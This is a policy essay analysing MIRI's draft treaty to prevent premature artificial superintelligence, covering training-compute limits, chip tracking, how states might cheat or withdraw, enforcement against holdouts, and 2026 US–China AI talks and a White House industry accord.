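The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has drafted a complete agreement to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that learning to do so might take decades. They offer the draft as something for governments to work towards, and admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

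Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence or let anyone in its jurisdiction work towards it. Since nobody can recognise a superintelligence in advance, the draft implements this ban through limits on training. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and monitors may pause it. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, and so is using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

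These limits are low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, and about thirty had been by 2025. People could keep using these models, but no one could train another on that scale. Scher and his co-authors chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach each size if an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and the chips work together without losses.

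| Number of H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A low limit leaves a wide margin of safety, but it bans training runs that are hard to detect. A thousand chips could reach the draft's limit in under two weeks, using about 1.4 megawatts of power. The PTBT could ban even tiny explosions because instruments detected most of them.

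The draft relies mainly on tracking chips to find violations. Any group of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to move into a monitored facility. In 2025 that much hardware cost around $500,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. A new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory to the scrapyard, and a site that could not show what its chips were doing would have to close. Because better methods could make these limits useless, the draft would also restrict research on more efficient chips, on training spread over many sites, and on ways to get much more capability from the same computation. Medical diagnosis and other narrow uses would stay legal.

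Most of this machinery comes from older treaties.

| Part of the MIRI draft | Earlier model |
|---|---|
| Ban on building or helping to build | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Moving chips to declared sites | START I, the US–Soviet missile treaty of 1991 |
| Monitoring chip factories | UN nuclear inspections and the missile treaty of 1987 |
| Short-notice inspections and rules for disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
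| Control of sensitive research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Force against a state that builds superintelligence | Chapter VII of the UN Charter |

Neither the PTBT nor the BWC is among the models that MIRI names, which makes sense, because neither has any inspectors to copy.

The draft seems to share one weakness with the BWC. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent on matters that include approving short-notice inspections and confirming violations. Unless the full text has an exception for the accused, China could block a finding against itself, as a permanent member of the Security Council can today under the BWC. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence service and the threat to leave or retaliate. That may be enough between two powers that watch each other closely, but they have roughly the same means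 without a treaty.

### How a ban would end

The BWC has no end date. A party may leave on much the same terms as a party to the PTBT, but it must also explain its reasons to the Security Council. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared these terms with those of other agreements on arms and the environment and found that no state has ever withdrawn from the BWC. Part of the reason may be that the Soviet Union had no need to withdraw from a treaty it could break in secret.

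States have used similar withdrawal clauses in other treaties. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many governments do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states that its drafters had not foreseen. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the treaty's limits on battleships then lapsed for every party.

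Finke finds no test in any of these treaties for when a ban has served its purpose. The BWC hardly needs one, because nobody expects germ weapons to become safe. A ban on advanced AI needs one more, because most of its supporters want the technology's benefits eventually, and a government may refuse to join if it sees no way for the ban to end. Finke considers several tests and finds fault with each. A panel of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments it advises. A long period without AI accidents would be little evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted the ban to continue could stage an accident.

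Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by then, they may extend the ban for two years or end it. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, which came before any binding cuts, but Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. Five years is a short time to reach such an agreement. Parties to the BWC have argued about verification, on and off, since the early 1990s. AI companies that expected the talks to fail could spend the fifth year preparing to race.

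Finke and MIRI disagree about how easily a state should be able to leave an agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members may ensure that the departing state keeps no capacity to build superintelligence.

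The table of training times supports MIRI's position here. A state that withdrew with 100,000 working chips could pass the draft's limit in an afternoon and reach a hundred times that limit in twelve days, so the length of the notice period matters less than who holds the chips when it ends. But a state that must surrender its chips before withdrawing isn't really free to withdraw, and Finke expects governments that feel trapped to be more inclined to cheat. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a key from each side to run, so that any member could halt everyone's training, but Finke assumes they won't exist in time.

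### A Biopreparat for AI

A government that signed MIRI's agreement intending to break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, would need chips that inspectors did not know about. The best source would be chips that existed before the agreement. Scher and his co-authors propose searching for these using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, spies and inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that there were ten million H100s in the world. If the search accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to pass the agreement's limit on training compute in three hours. If it accounted for 99.99%, a government holding all 1,000 missing chips could still pass the limit in twelve days, but would need three years to reach 100 times the limit.

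Small-scale cheating might not achieve much at first, because the limit is so far below today's largest training runs. This is an advantage over the BWC, under which a few hidden vials of a pathogen can be grown into a stockpile.

A cheater could also split the work among twenty-four groups of sixteen chips, each just small enough to escape the rules. Together, the groups would cost about $12 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they worked as one machine. They would work much less efficiently over ordinary internet connections, and the draft restricts research on closing that gap, but it is unclear whether such research would stop in every country.

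Cheating would get easier over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the thousand hidden chips would be enough. Daley points out another gap: some newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. The Coalition Technical Body could lower the limits in response, and its director could do so alone for thirty days in an emergency. But each reduction would bring more ordinary work under the rules, and the newly forbidden runs would be smaller and harder to detect.

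Biopreparat would have found the limits on research in MIRI's draft the easiest to evade. Its institutes made real medicines, and a secret AI institute could also design real drugs, which the draft allows. An inspector who found mathematicians studying how to train a drug model cheaply would have to judge what the method was for. A new training method also fits in a notebook, so inspectors may find no specialized equipment comparable to a fermenter. MIRI would rely on interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers.

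Whistleblowers are less likely to expose a small secret project than a large one. The Soviet programme had about 65,000 staff, and its first senior defection came fourteen years after the BWC entered into force, which is about one such defection for every 900,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have one senior defection about every 1,800 years. The comparison is crude, because secrecy and the KGB kept Soviet staff quiet, while AI researchers in freer countries change jobs often and talk a great deal. In a closed country, though, a small AI team would be much easier to keep secret than Biopreparat was, and the team could be smaller still if AI systems did part of the research.

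Speed matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons. Evidence about the Sverdlovsk accident took thirteen years to become convincing, and by then the Soviet programme was ending anyway. A detection system that finds a forbidden training run after the cheat has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. The MIRI draft gives an accused party five days to answer an inquiry, which is quick for diplomacy. That would leave a week to stop a twelve-day run, if somebody noticed on the first day and the Council agreed at once.

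### A holdout that has to succeed only once

A state that refused to join an AI ban would be easier to detect than one that joined and cheated, but it would pose a greater danger than France and China did when they stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The world could wait for those two countries to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If a state outside an AI ban built a system that nobody could control, the danger might never end.

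The treaty would also have less time. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the pause would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. This is a clear case of the recklessness advantage, since the more carefully the members kept the ban, the faster they would lose their lead to outsiders.

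If the members of an AI ban lost their lead over outside states, they could abandon the ban. The PTBT survived China's first bomb largely because the superpowers were so far ahead. Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because an outside state might catch up, and he would leave it out if there were no such state.

MIRI proposes that members of a ban put pressure on countries that stay outside it and, as a last resort, attack them. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment for making them, offer security and access to AI for permitted uses to countries that joined, and impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused. The chip controls are the strongest part because they would take away the means to develop dangerous AI without having to change anyone's mind. They would weaken as more countries learned to make good chips.

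If nothing else worked, Article XII would allow narrow cyber or military strikes on the facilities. The attacker would have to publicly explain its reasons, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the strike had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that states frightened enough by superintelligence would attack anyway, and that it is better to have rules for such attacks.

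The threat of bombing may deter a small country with one data centre. It is much less likely to deter Russia, which could respond with nuclear weapons, because a determined holdout won't be stopped by a threat nobody believes. A false alarm could also lead to an attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and evidence about what a foreign laboratory intends to do with its chips would often be weaker than the evidence in that case. MIRI argues that the alternative is worse, but that depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may accept a treaty that permits bombing, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would probably see a war over a data centre as the greater danger.

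### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have discussed AI, but nothing like a ban on dangerous development. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

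The channel would have been useful in the Australian breach, which OpenAI took weeks to report. For now the channel is mostly an intention. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other. He said they would probably also need to hire technical staff. By mid-November officials had not said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

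US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Comparing methods could lead to the joint trials that Daley recommends, although it is not the same as testing each other's models.

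Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, how anyone would monitor the promise.

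A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would be very hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation before pressing the button. Countries would also give up little by making this promise, since few commanders want a machine to start a war for them, and it would not restrict AI development.

The first stage of MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty includes domestic tracking of chips and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The second includes secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. So the two governments have put in place part of the second stage but little of the first. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

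The strictest American rules on computing power exist to keep China behind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rules have legal force, and enforcing them means finding out who owns and rents the chips, which a ban would also require. But a Chinese government that expects Washington to use this information against it has good reason to hide its chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

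### The White House accord

Trump has said that he opposes any rules that would "stifle" AI, and his main domestic measure is voluntary. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump said he would appoint someone to monitor the accord.

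The accord therefore has a means of checking, which the US–China dialogue lacks. An auditor with access to a company's records might have noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI told Australia. But a company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law. The auditor would also check whether a company followed its own controls, and the accord sets no limit on what the six companies may build.
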